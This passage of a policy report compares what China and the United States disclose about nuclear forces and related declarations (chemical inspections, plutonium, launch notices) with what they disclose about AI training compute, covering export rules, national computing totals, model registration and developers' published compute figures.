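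The inequality was real, though Fu's comparison exaggerated it. His figure of 6,000 American warheads included about 2,000 retired ones. Counting only military stockpiles, the United States had 3,750 warheads and China had a little over 200 by the Pentagon's estimate, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The ratio is now about 6 to 1 because China has built more. To come down to 620, the United States would have to retire more than four-fifths of its stockpile.

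China's condition has not changed much as the gap has narrowed. In its 2025 white paper, China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions" and that all nuclear-weapon states should join disarmament negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It does not say what ratio or number would make them ripe.

Fu was still open to bilateral talks with the United States on strategic stability, nuclear risks, no first use and missile defence. Chinese and American officials held a consultation on arms control in Washington in November 2023, but China gave no numbers. In July 2024, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had suspended discussion of another round, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

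The suspension fits the idea that Beijing uses talks as leverage, and also what Rust describes as a long-standing disagreement about crises. American officials want guardrails and ways to manage escalation, which they say would help improve relations, while Chinese officials want the relationship to improve first so that crises do not arise. In the white paper, China condemns the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for risk reduction. A government that holds this view would see little point in discussing nuclear risks with a country that was arming Taiwan.

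On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Officials had low hopes for a major deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The leaders issued a four-point declaration, which both the White House and the Chinese government published. The first three points covered United Nations reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court, and the last covered nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation.

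The declaration contained no numbers, limits or promise to exchange data. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had said beforehand that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations.

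Still, the format was a change. In 2020 Fu had called it "ridiculous" to speak of three largest nuclear powers, and said that China belonged with Britain and France. China's estimated stockpile is now larger than the sum of the ceilings those two countries last announced. At Shenzhen, where Xi was the host, Trump opened by calling the United States, Russia and China the world's largest nuclear powers "by far".

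In *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Kang writes that Beijing still wants Washington and Moscow to cut their nuclear arsenals substantially before it accepts any limits. Xi called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. He also made two more practical proposals, regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, which China could carry out without revealing how many warheads it has.

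## What China does declare, and what it stopped declaring

China's other declarations are the best available evidence of whether its refusal to state a warhead number is part of a general habit of secrecy or confined to nuclear weapons. China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times, and it says it reports its military spending to the United Nations every year. It also used to report its civilian plutonium stock, but it sent its last such report in 2017, two and a half years before work began on the first of the new silo fields.

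### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. Because many of their ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses, it requires its 193 members to report on civilian plants too. *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, quotes the requirement that each member "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". Each member reports what its plants did last year and what it expects them to do next year.

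The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A fourth category covers other plants that make organic chemicals. The OPCW (2025) gives the worldwide figures for 2024, and the last column below shows the number of plants per inspection.

| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
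|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

China has more of these plants than any other member. According to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, a Chinese report on carrying out the treaty in 2015, the country had a quarter of all declared industrial facilities. If that share still holds, China now declares nearly 1,400. Beijing has to collect data from many companies to declare them, as it would to declare AI chips.

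In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office says that China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a total of 710 by March 2025. These are Chinese figures, but they are consistent with the OPCW's own count of one large category. The OPCW (2024) reports 168 inspections in China of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there during the Second World War. Together with the 508 industrial inspections, these account for all but 25 of the 701.

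The record total of inspections reflects the size of China's chemical industry as much as its openness, because a member cannot refuse a routine inspection without breaking the treaty. Still, China has complied for decades, and foreign inspectors have repeatedly entered its plants to check its declarations.

The checks have limits. The OPCW's inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at any industrial site in 2024, but they asked for fuller declarations after 108 of their 200 visits. Trade provides a second check, since the exporter and importer both report the same shipment. In the 2023 data, 567 of the 807 shipments large enough to require both reports showed discrepancies. Most were probably bookkeeping errors, which suggests that even honest governments find it hard to produce matching figures.

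Inspections of declared plants also reveal little about undeclared ones. Syria amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production plant, four research sites and many munitions. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still unresolved. No comparable omissions have been found in China, but hundreds of visits to declared plants could not rule them out.

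The abandoned Japanese weapons are a special case because the treaty makes Japan pay to destroy them, so China gains by declaring them. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items, 12 more than Japan had, and 118,620 of them had been destroyed. In the white paper, Beijing complains that Japan has still not given "comprehensive, detailed and accurate information" about where the rest are.

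China also makes declarations that nobody inspects. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has submitted data every year since 1988 under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. Members agreed to exchange this data to build confidence, though the treaty itself does not require it.

### The plutonium reports

In late 1997 China and eight other countries sent notes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about how they would manage plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists the others as Belgium, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Under the guidelines they adopted, each country would report its civilian plutonium stock every year, and the IAEA would circulate the figures. The commitment was political, and a country that stopped reporting would face no penalty.

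China sent its last plutonium report to the IAEA on 18 September 2017, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). It declared 40.9 kg of separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from used reactor fuel) as of 31 December 2016. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, tracks these reports. Its *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) found that, as of 2 March 2026, China had sent no reports for 2017 through 2024. IPFM's June update still described the reports as having stopped.

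China is the only one of the nine countries to have gone years without reporting, though others have been late or missed a year. The United States did not submit a report for 2023, but it did for 2024. Russia stopped sending Washington its New START data in 2023 but kept reporting its civilian plutonium, which stood at 66.1 tonnes at the end of 2024.

Outsiders could not fully check the reports even when China sent them. Of the 379 tonnes that all the participants declared for the end of 2024, only about 146 were under international safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether civilian material stays in civilian use. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that China has opened 30 nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards. Its examples include power reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, but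 no plant for separating plutonium.

The 40.9 kg was trivial next to China's military stock. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that China has about 3 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. Spread over 620 warheads, that is 4.8 kg each, so the civilian stock would have been enough for eight warheads.

The missing reports matter because China has since been building civilian facilities that could supply plutonium for warheads. It wound down its military plutonium production in the late 1980s, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body. Its military stock therefore limits how many warheads it can make, unless it also uses civilian plutonium. The foundation estimates that civilian facilities could supply enough for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if Beijing disregarded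 the political risks. At the lower rate, China would have enough plutonium to double its present arsenal in a little over six years.

Annual reports would help outsiders notice such a diversion. Suppose analysts calculate from the operation of China's civilian plants that the plants separated 500 kg of plutonium in a year, but the declared stock rises by only 200 kg. The other 300 kg should be in reactor fuel, and if no reactor has received it, it may have gone to the weapons programme. Analysts couldn't calculate this gap without a declared stock. A government willing to divert plutonium could also falsify the report, but its false figures would have to be consistent with what outsiders knew about its plants.

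Some specialists doubt that China's new reactors will supply plutonium for its arsenal. The main worry is the two CFR-600s, fast breeder reactors that can produce more plutonium than they consume. IPFM points out that Russia provides fuel and technology for them, and that material produced with this help cannot be used for military purposes. A 2018 agreement commits Russia to supplying fuel for a CFR-600's whole working life. This is a serious legal obstacle, but outsiders generally understand the arrangement to cover only the first reactor, though the second reportedly uses Russian fuel too. It would also be up to Moscow to object to a breach.

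The timing looks suspicious. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's size to 2015 and 2016, so the reports stopped after Beijing had planned the build-up but before outsiders could see it. Officials may have stopped reporting because they realised the reports would soon reveal how much material they had for new warheads.

But China also sent at least one report after that decision, so whoever planned the build-up either saw no problem with the reports at first or had no say over them. The lapse may instead have begun because officials wanted to protect the civilian programme, or through neglect. IPFM's updates include no explanation from China. Neglect becomes harder to believe with each missed year, since foreign analysts have complained about the gap and China could fill it with one short letter.

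### Warning before a missile launch

China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in December 2020 they extended the agreement by ten years. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, notes that it sets a standard of 24 hours' notice, as the American-Soviet agreement of 1988 does. The agreement with Russia is China's closest equivalent to the New START data exchange, although it covers only launches.

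China has no such agreement with the United States and decides each time whom to warn and when. On 25 September 2024 it fired an ICBM into the Pacific, its first long-range test there since 1980. The Foreign Ministry says that it notified Russia, the United States and other countries. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) reports that the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France each got less than 24 hours' notice.

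On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead about 7,300 km into the South Pacific. Australia had about 23 hours' warning, according to Rodgers and colleagues, but the United States and Japan had only a few. New Zealand's foreign minister said his government was told just "hours" before. The US State Department complained that the notice lacked key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). A Chinese defence spokesman cited the same notice as proof of the armed forces' openness (Xinhua, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026).

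In August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026) says a notice should give the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the direction. Many of these governments belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, a political agreement among 145 countries that includes launch notices. China has not joined. Rodgers and colleagues say the code requires 24 hours' notice, but Liang says it sets no deadline and that members have only recommended one among themselves. If Liang is right, China's 23 hours' notice to Australia was an hour shorter than members recommend, and China had never accepted that recommendation.

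Beijing's choice of whom to warn suggests that the notices are mainly for safety. The country with the longest known warning in 2026 was close to the landing zone, while China's chief nuclear rival got a few hours. Liang also reports that when China fires long-range missiles towards its own western regions, it often announces nothing unless another country reveals the test. But when a missile is due to land in the open Pacific, ships and aircraft have to keep clear, and the warnings to them are public anyway. The July warnings also revealed a planned second launch, from the Bohai Sea, that China then cancelled.

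Other countries can easily check these notices, because American satellites detect the heat of a launch whether or not anyone has announced it. But a notice reveals very little about China's ability to retaliate. After the July test, outsiders could not agree on the type of missile. A Taiwanese intelligence official identified it as a JL-2, and Kristensen and colleagues thought so too, but Rodgers and colleagues believe the published photographs are not enough to identify it. From waters near China, the JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States, but the newer JL-3 can reach most of it.

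### Reports on treaties and spending

The five nuclear-weapon states agreed at the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to report on how they were carrying out the treaty, and in 2013 they settled on common headings for the reports. The commitment to report is also political. China had submitted six reports by November 2025, according to its white paper, and it published another in April 2026 for that year's review conference.

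The 2026 report counts 59 power reactors in operation at the end of 2025, with a capacity of 62.48 million kilowatts, and 53 more under construction or awaiting approval. It names the five types of strategic missile that China displayed at the September 2025 parade, but gives no numbers for them and no warhead total. It describes the forces as at "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. Nobody has the right to carry out inspections to check these statements.

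The report also says that some disclosures could help nuclear weapons spread, a reason for secrecy that Fu Cong did not give in 2020. This is a good argument against publishing warhead designs but a poor one against publishing the total number of warheads, as American officials concluded when they reviewed their own figures in 2010.

China is more willing to show foreigners its abandoned nuclear sites than its active ones. In March 2026 it took ambassadors and other representatives of nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it had abandoned when construction was 85 per cent complete. The national report presents the plant as evidence of restraint, but a visit to it reveals nothing about the present arsenal.

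China's last regular declaration is of its military spending. According to the white paper, China has submitted annual figures to the United Nations since 2007, each covering the previous fiscal year. Reporting is voluntary, and the United Nations does not audit the figures. A spending total covers everything from food to warships, so it would be little help in counting warheads.

### Which feature goes with silence

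The table lists these declarations along with two that China has never made: its number of warheads, and the number and location of its silos. The column on the second-strike force shows whether each piece of information could help a rival judge the force's size or plan an attack on it.

| Subject | Legally binding | Reciprocal | Bears on second-strike force | Others can check | China's practice |
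|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | yes | yes | no | yes, by inspection | declares |
| Biological research | no | yes | no | no | declares, by its own account |
| Launch notices to Russia | yes | yes | hardly | yes | agreement in force |
| Launch notices to others | no | no | hardly | yes | declares, at short notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty reports | no | yes | not as written | no | declares |
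| Military spending | no | yes | hardly | no | declares, by its own account |
| Civilian plutonium | no | yes | yes, through future warheads | only roughly | stopped after the 2016 figure |
| Warhead total | no | no | yes | no | never declared |
| Silos | no | no | hardly, since satellites see them | yes | never declared |

The second-strike column best matches what China does and doesn't declare. It is right in eight of the nine rows, missing only the silos. Reciprocity is right in seven. It fails on plutonium, where China stopped declaring although the others continued, and on the Pacific notices, which China gives without any agreement. Legal obligation and the ability to check are each right in only five. China has kept its two binding commitments, as far as anyone can tell, but it also makes several declarations that no treaty requires. The ability to check fails, for example, on the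 silos, which China doesn't declare although they are visible from space, and on the military budget, which it reports although nobody can audit it.

China reported its civilian plutonium for years while the amounts were too small to affect its arsenal, and stopped when the civilian programme was about to become large enough to matter for weapons. This pattern counts against the idea that Beijing is secretive about everything, and also against the idea that it simply discloses civilian matters and hides military ones.

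The silos suggest that China may decide what to declare on political grounds. Beijing seems to avoid any official statement about how big its nuclear force is or could become, even when the information would hardly help an attacker. This rule fits all nine cases, but it comes close to restating the silence it is meant to explain.

Nine cases are also too few to support much confidence, particularly as several depend on one another. Plutonium, warheads and silos all belong to one build-up and may reflect a single decision. The scores are judgements too. If the Russian restrictions are taken to mean that civilian plutonium has no real bearing on the second-strike force, that feature drops to seven and ties with reciprocity.

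The evidence on legal obligation is limited because China chose which obligations to accept. It has bound itself to make declarations about chemical plants and missile launches, where disclosure does little harm to its nuclear force. It has never accepted a binding duty to declare anything about the size of that force, so its compliance with such a duty is untested.

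## What the two countries disclose about AI compute and training runs

No treaty obliges the United States or China to declare AI compute, so public disclosure depends on each country's own rules and companies. China publishes a national total for its computing capacity and the United States does not, the reverse of their practice with warheads. For about a year, Washington required companies to report their largest clusters and training runs, but only to the government.

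### The American reporting duty

President Biden created that duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Companies working on the most capable AI models had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, their protections against theft, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who had or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

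A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had fast links between its machines and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier has exactly that theoretical speed. At 40 per cent use, it would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

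The order did not specify how precise the numbers in those operations had to be. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The threshold was therefore about 100,000 of these chips if counted at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed making the reports quarterly, with each covering the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had reported "no changes" seven times. Commerce promised to treat all of this as confidential.

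The scheme looked more like the New START database than the published stockpile total in its level of detail. But Washington was collecting the data from its own companies and had no other government to exchange it with.

The proposal never became a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 actions cancelled together. The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and do not mention AI. The document gives no sign that anyone had examined compute reporting and found it harmful. The reporting depended on who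 was president, as did disclosure of the stockpile total.

### What American rules ask for now

Tam's *United States*, a legal overview from late 2026, describes federal AI safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that bills for mandatory ones have not become law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order covers models that score high enough in classified tests of hacking ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This is a sensible way to find dangerous models, but a developer can take part without revealing how large its training run was.

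California and New York still use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models their AI safety laws cover, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. New York lawmakers had also planned to define a "large" developer by compute, but they switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

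Neither state asks developers to report their FLOP totals. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists only identity, contact details and some ownership information. A company that publishes a framework because California requires it does reveal that it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Both states count any later fine-tuning towards the threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting one run into an original and a follow-up.

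Congress may soon require more disclosure. In June 2026 two House Democrats introduced a bill that would make every AI data centre above 50 megawatts report its environmental impact each year, with most of the reports made public (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). If the reports included electricity use, they would come close to a declaration of compute. Assuming each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 50-megawatt site could run roughly 36,000 of them.

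For now, the federal government asks its most searching questions about compute when American chips abroad serve Chinese customers. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, introduced a licensing rule for such cases. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

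BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit operations, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 per second, or about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster at the BIS threshold could still do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in about four months, about as many as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its best-known model of 2024.

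The rule also requires exporters to keep records of the checks that a data centre makes on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports. Shipments to American-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are exempt from new licence requirements but require monthly reports. American officials may therefore learn more about a small Chinese project in Malaysia than about a very large American one in Texas.

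### Beijing's national totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports the country's computing capacity in exaFLOPS (10^18 operations per second). In October 2023 the ministry and five other departments set a target of more than 300 exaFLOPS by 2025, 35 per cent of it for AI. By the ministry's count, China had 280 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 of "intelligent computing", the official term for AI hardware. For June 2025 it reported 788 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing alone.

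China's reported AI computing capacity rose almost ninefold in six months partly because the unit changed. The earlier figures count 32-bit operations and the later one counts 16-bit operations, which AI chips perform much faster. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do about 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second and 312 trillion 16-bit ones, or 16 times as many, so the change of unit could explain nearly the whole jump. The new unit is better for measuring AI compute, but a graph that combined the old and new figures would be badly misleading.

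At 16-bit precision, 788 exaFLOPS equals the peak speed of about 800,000 H100s, or of roughly eight clusters at the threshold in Biden's order. But the total combines many kinds of chips in many places, so readers cannot tell from it how many are in clusters large enough for a major training run, how many were made by Nvidia or by Huawei, or who owns them. This is like a nuclear state publishing the combined explosive power of its arsenal but not the number of warheads. The figure covers only computing centres in China, so it also leaves out any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

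Figures for computing capacity also don't show how much of it is used. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments had rushed to build AI data centres, often without customers for them.

Beijing probably publishes its total computing capacity for domestic reasons. The government sets targets for computing capacity, as it does for railways, and a rising total shows that officials are meeting them. Those officials have a reason to overstate capacity, and no outsider audits the total. Publishing a warhead total would not serve the same purpose, since Beijing says it keeps only the minimum number it needs.

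### What model registration gives Chinese regulators

Chinese regulators also collect information about individual models. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Its public list gives little more than the name of the service, the company, the place and the date.

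The filings themselves are much longer, and most of their content concerns political and legal control of content, including where the training data came from, which keywords the company blocks and how the model answers sensitive test questions. According to Chinese law firms' guides to the application form, it also covers the computing resources used for training if the company built the model itself. If companies complete that part properly, the Chinese government has been collecting some of the information that the US government requested in 2024 but no longer requests.

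The record would still be incomplete, because the rules do not apply to models that a company develops for research or internal use and never offers to the public in China. The authorities could presumably demand such information from any company, but they would not learn of a large training run through registration alone until someone wanted to release the model.

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V3

American companies used to publish more. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI stated that training had taken 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Anyone could also calculate this total from two other numbers in the paper, the model's 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on.

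To estimate training compute, researchers usually multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the published figure.

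OpenAI stopped giving these numbers with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, and gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. Outsiders have had to estimate GPT-4's training compute since.

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a useful contrast. The model has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only part of itself for each token. Only the active parameters, 37 billion of them, count in the estimate. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is

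6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The same report allows a partial check. DeepSeek wrote that this stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is 54 days of work, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 35 per cent of its maximum speed at 16 bits. That rate is plausible, so the two sets of figures are consistent. But DeepSeek supplied both, so their consistency doesn't rule out careful falsification.

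The estimate also leaves out the later stages of training, which were small for this model, and all the earlier experiments and failed attempts. DeepSeek warned that its cost figure excluded the earlier research. Even if the true number were ten times higher, DeepSeek-V3 would have been well below 10^26 operations, so an American company that trained the same model would not have had to report the run under Biden's order.

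### Open models and closed ones

The contrast between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 may reflect DeepSeek's decision to publish its model's weights, rather than greater openness among Chinese companies in general. Weights are the values of a model's parameters, and publishing them let anyone download and run DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights secret. A company that publishes the weights cannot hide the number of parameters, and it wants outside developers to understand and use the model.

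American companies have also disclosed compute for models with published weights. In July 2024 Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI did not give the number of operations for gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, but reported that training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak throughput, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations.

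Chinese companies disclose less when they keep a model closed. Alibaba announced in September 2025 that Qwen3-Max had over a trillion parameters and had trained on 36 trillion tokens. It did not give the number of active parameters, which is needed to calculate the training compute.

The same pattern appears in two models from February 2026. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5 and reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed American model, has hundreds of pages, mostly on capabilities and safety tests, but includes no parameter count or compute figure.

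| Model | Developer's country | Weights published | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | United States | no | 3.14 × 10^23 | stated |
| GPT-4 (2023) | United States | no | undisclosed | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | yes | 3.8 × 10^25 | stated |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | China | yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | parameters and tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | United States | yes | about 3 × 10^24 | chip-hours |
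| Qwen3-Max (2025) | China | no | undisclosed | active parameters missing |
| GLM-5 (2026) | China | yes | 6.8 × 10^24 | parameters and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | United States | no | undisclosed | |

In all seven of these cases since 2023, whether a developer published a model's weights predicts whether it disclosed the compute, and nationality is a worse predictor. The eight models were hand-picked, so they may not be representative. Nationality matters indirectly, because the strongest Chinese models have more often had open weights than the strongest American ones. If Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their best models, they will probably stop disclosing compute too.

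Training compute is becoming harder to estimate even for the open models. The six-times formula covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and they rarely disclose how much compute that takes.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale and found that the average had fallen to 40, from 58 the year before. Training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, by the same researchers, says this opacity extends across "the entire industry" and notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, the successor to the model in the table.

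Companies' behaviour changed less than the 18-point drop suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, made several old ones harder and scored four companies for the first time. Two of these, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese, and both scored below the average. This is consistent with DeepSeek's openness about V3, because the index covers far more than the size of a training run, including data sources, energy use and what happens after release, and even an excellent engineering report can omit most of that.

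### Why a company may reveal a training run but hide its chips

Export controls give Chinese companies a particular reason not to disclose their hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a list of the chips used in a training run could show that someone broke American law. A FLOP total does not reveal whose chips the company used.

DeepSeek took little risk in naming the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. But it did not publish its total chip holdings. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. If the estimate is right, the cluster in the V3 report was about 4 per cent of the total. DeepSeek did not acknowledge owning A100s, which the first American export controls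 had covered, until September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*.

Smuggled chips give a developer the clearest reason not to disclose its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia B300s were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. A developer that trained a model on such chips could report the number of operations with little risk, but if it named the chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could try to trace the supplier and cut it off.

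National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips partly because Chinese companies could apparently rent chips there that they were not allowed to buy. In its November 2026 rule, BIS took the position that such rentals had been illegal since 2023. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past deals "contestable". Whether or not those claims hold up in court, a Chinese company that had openly described its rented cluster in 2024 would now regret it, and companies will remember this the next time someone asks them to be transparent.

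Other governments may reveal the rentals anyway. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Even the legal purchases became public through the US government. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee later released the licensing records. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. If all had been H200s,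 which are about as fast as H100s, they would have added about 870 exaFLOPS, more than all the AI computing Beijing had declared for June 2025.

American companies have no such legal worry at home, but they compete with each other. A rival that knows how much compute went into a model can estimate what the model cost, and can judge how efficient the developer's methods are by comparing the compute with the model's performance. Details of a company's chips would help rivals guess when its next model will be ready and how large it could be.

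Competition also gives American companies some reasons to talk about hardware. Listed companies have to report their capital spending, and a large cluster impresses investors and recruits. Elon Musk's xAI, which scored poorly in the transparency index, has boasted about the number of chips at its data centre in Memphis. American developers therefore tend to be more open about their chips than about their training runs. Chinese developers with open models tend to disclose more about their training runs than about their chips, and neither group has much reason to publish both.

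### European rules for both countries' companies

The European Union's AI Act is the one major law that requires the same information about compute from American and Chinese developers. It applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training, such as the number of operations, along with the training time and energy use. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public has no right to see it. Providers do have to publish a summary of their training data.

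The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. A model released under a free and open licence is exempt from the documentation duty unless it poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3's training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and GLM-5's took about two-thirds of it. Chinese developers could therefore release strong open models in Europe without having to give the AI Office a compute figure, although their own reports contain enough information to estimate one.

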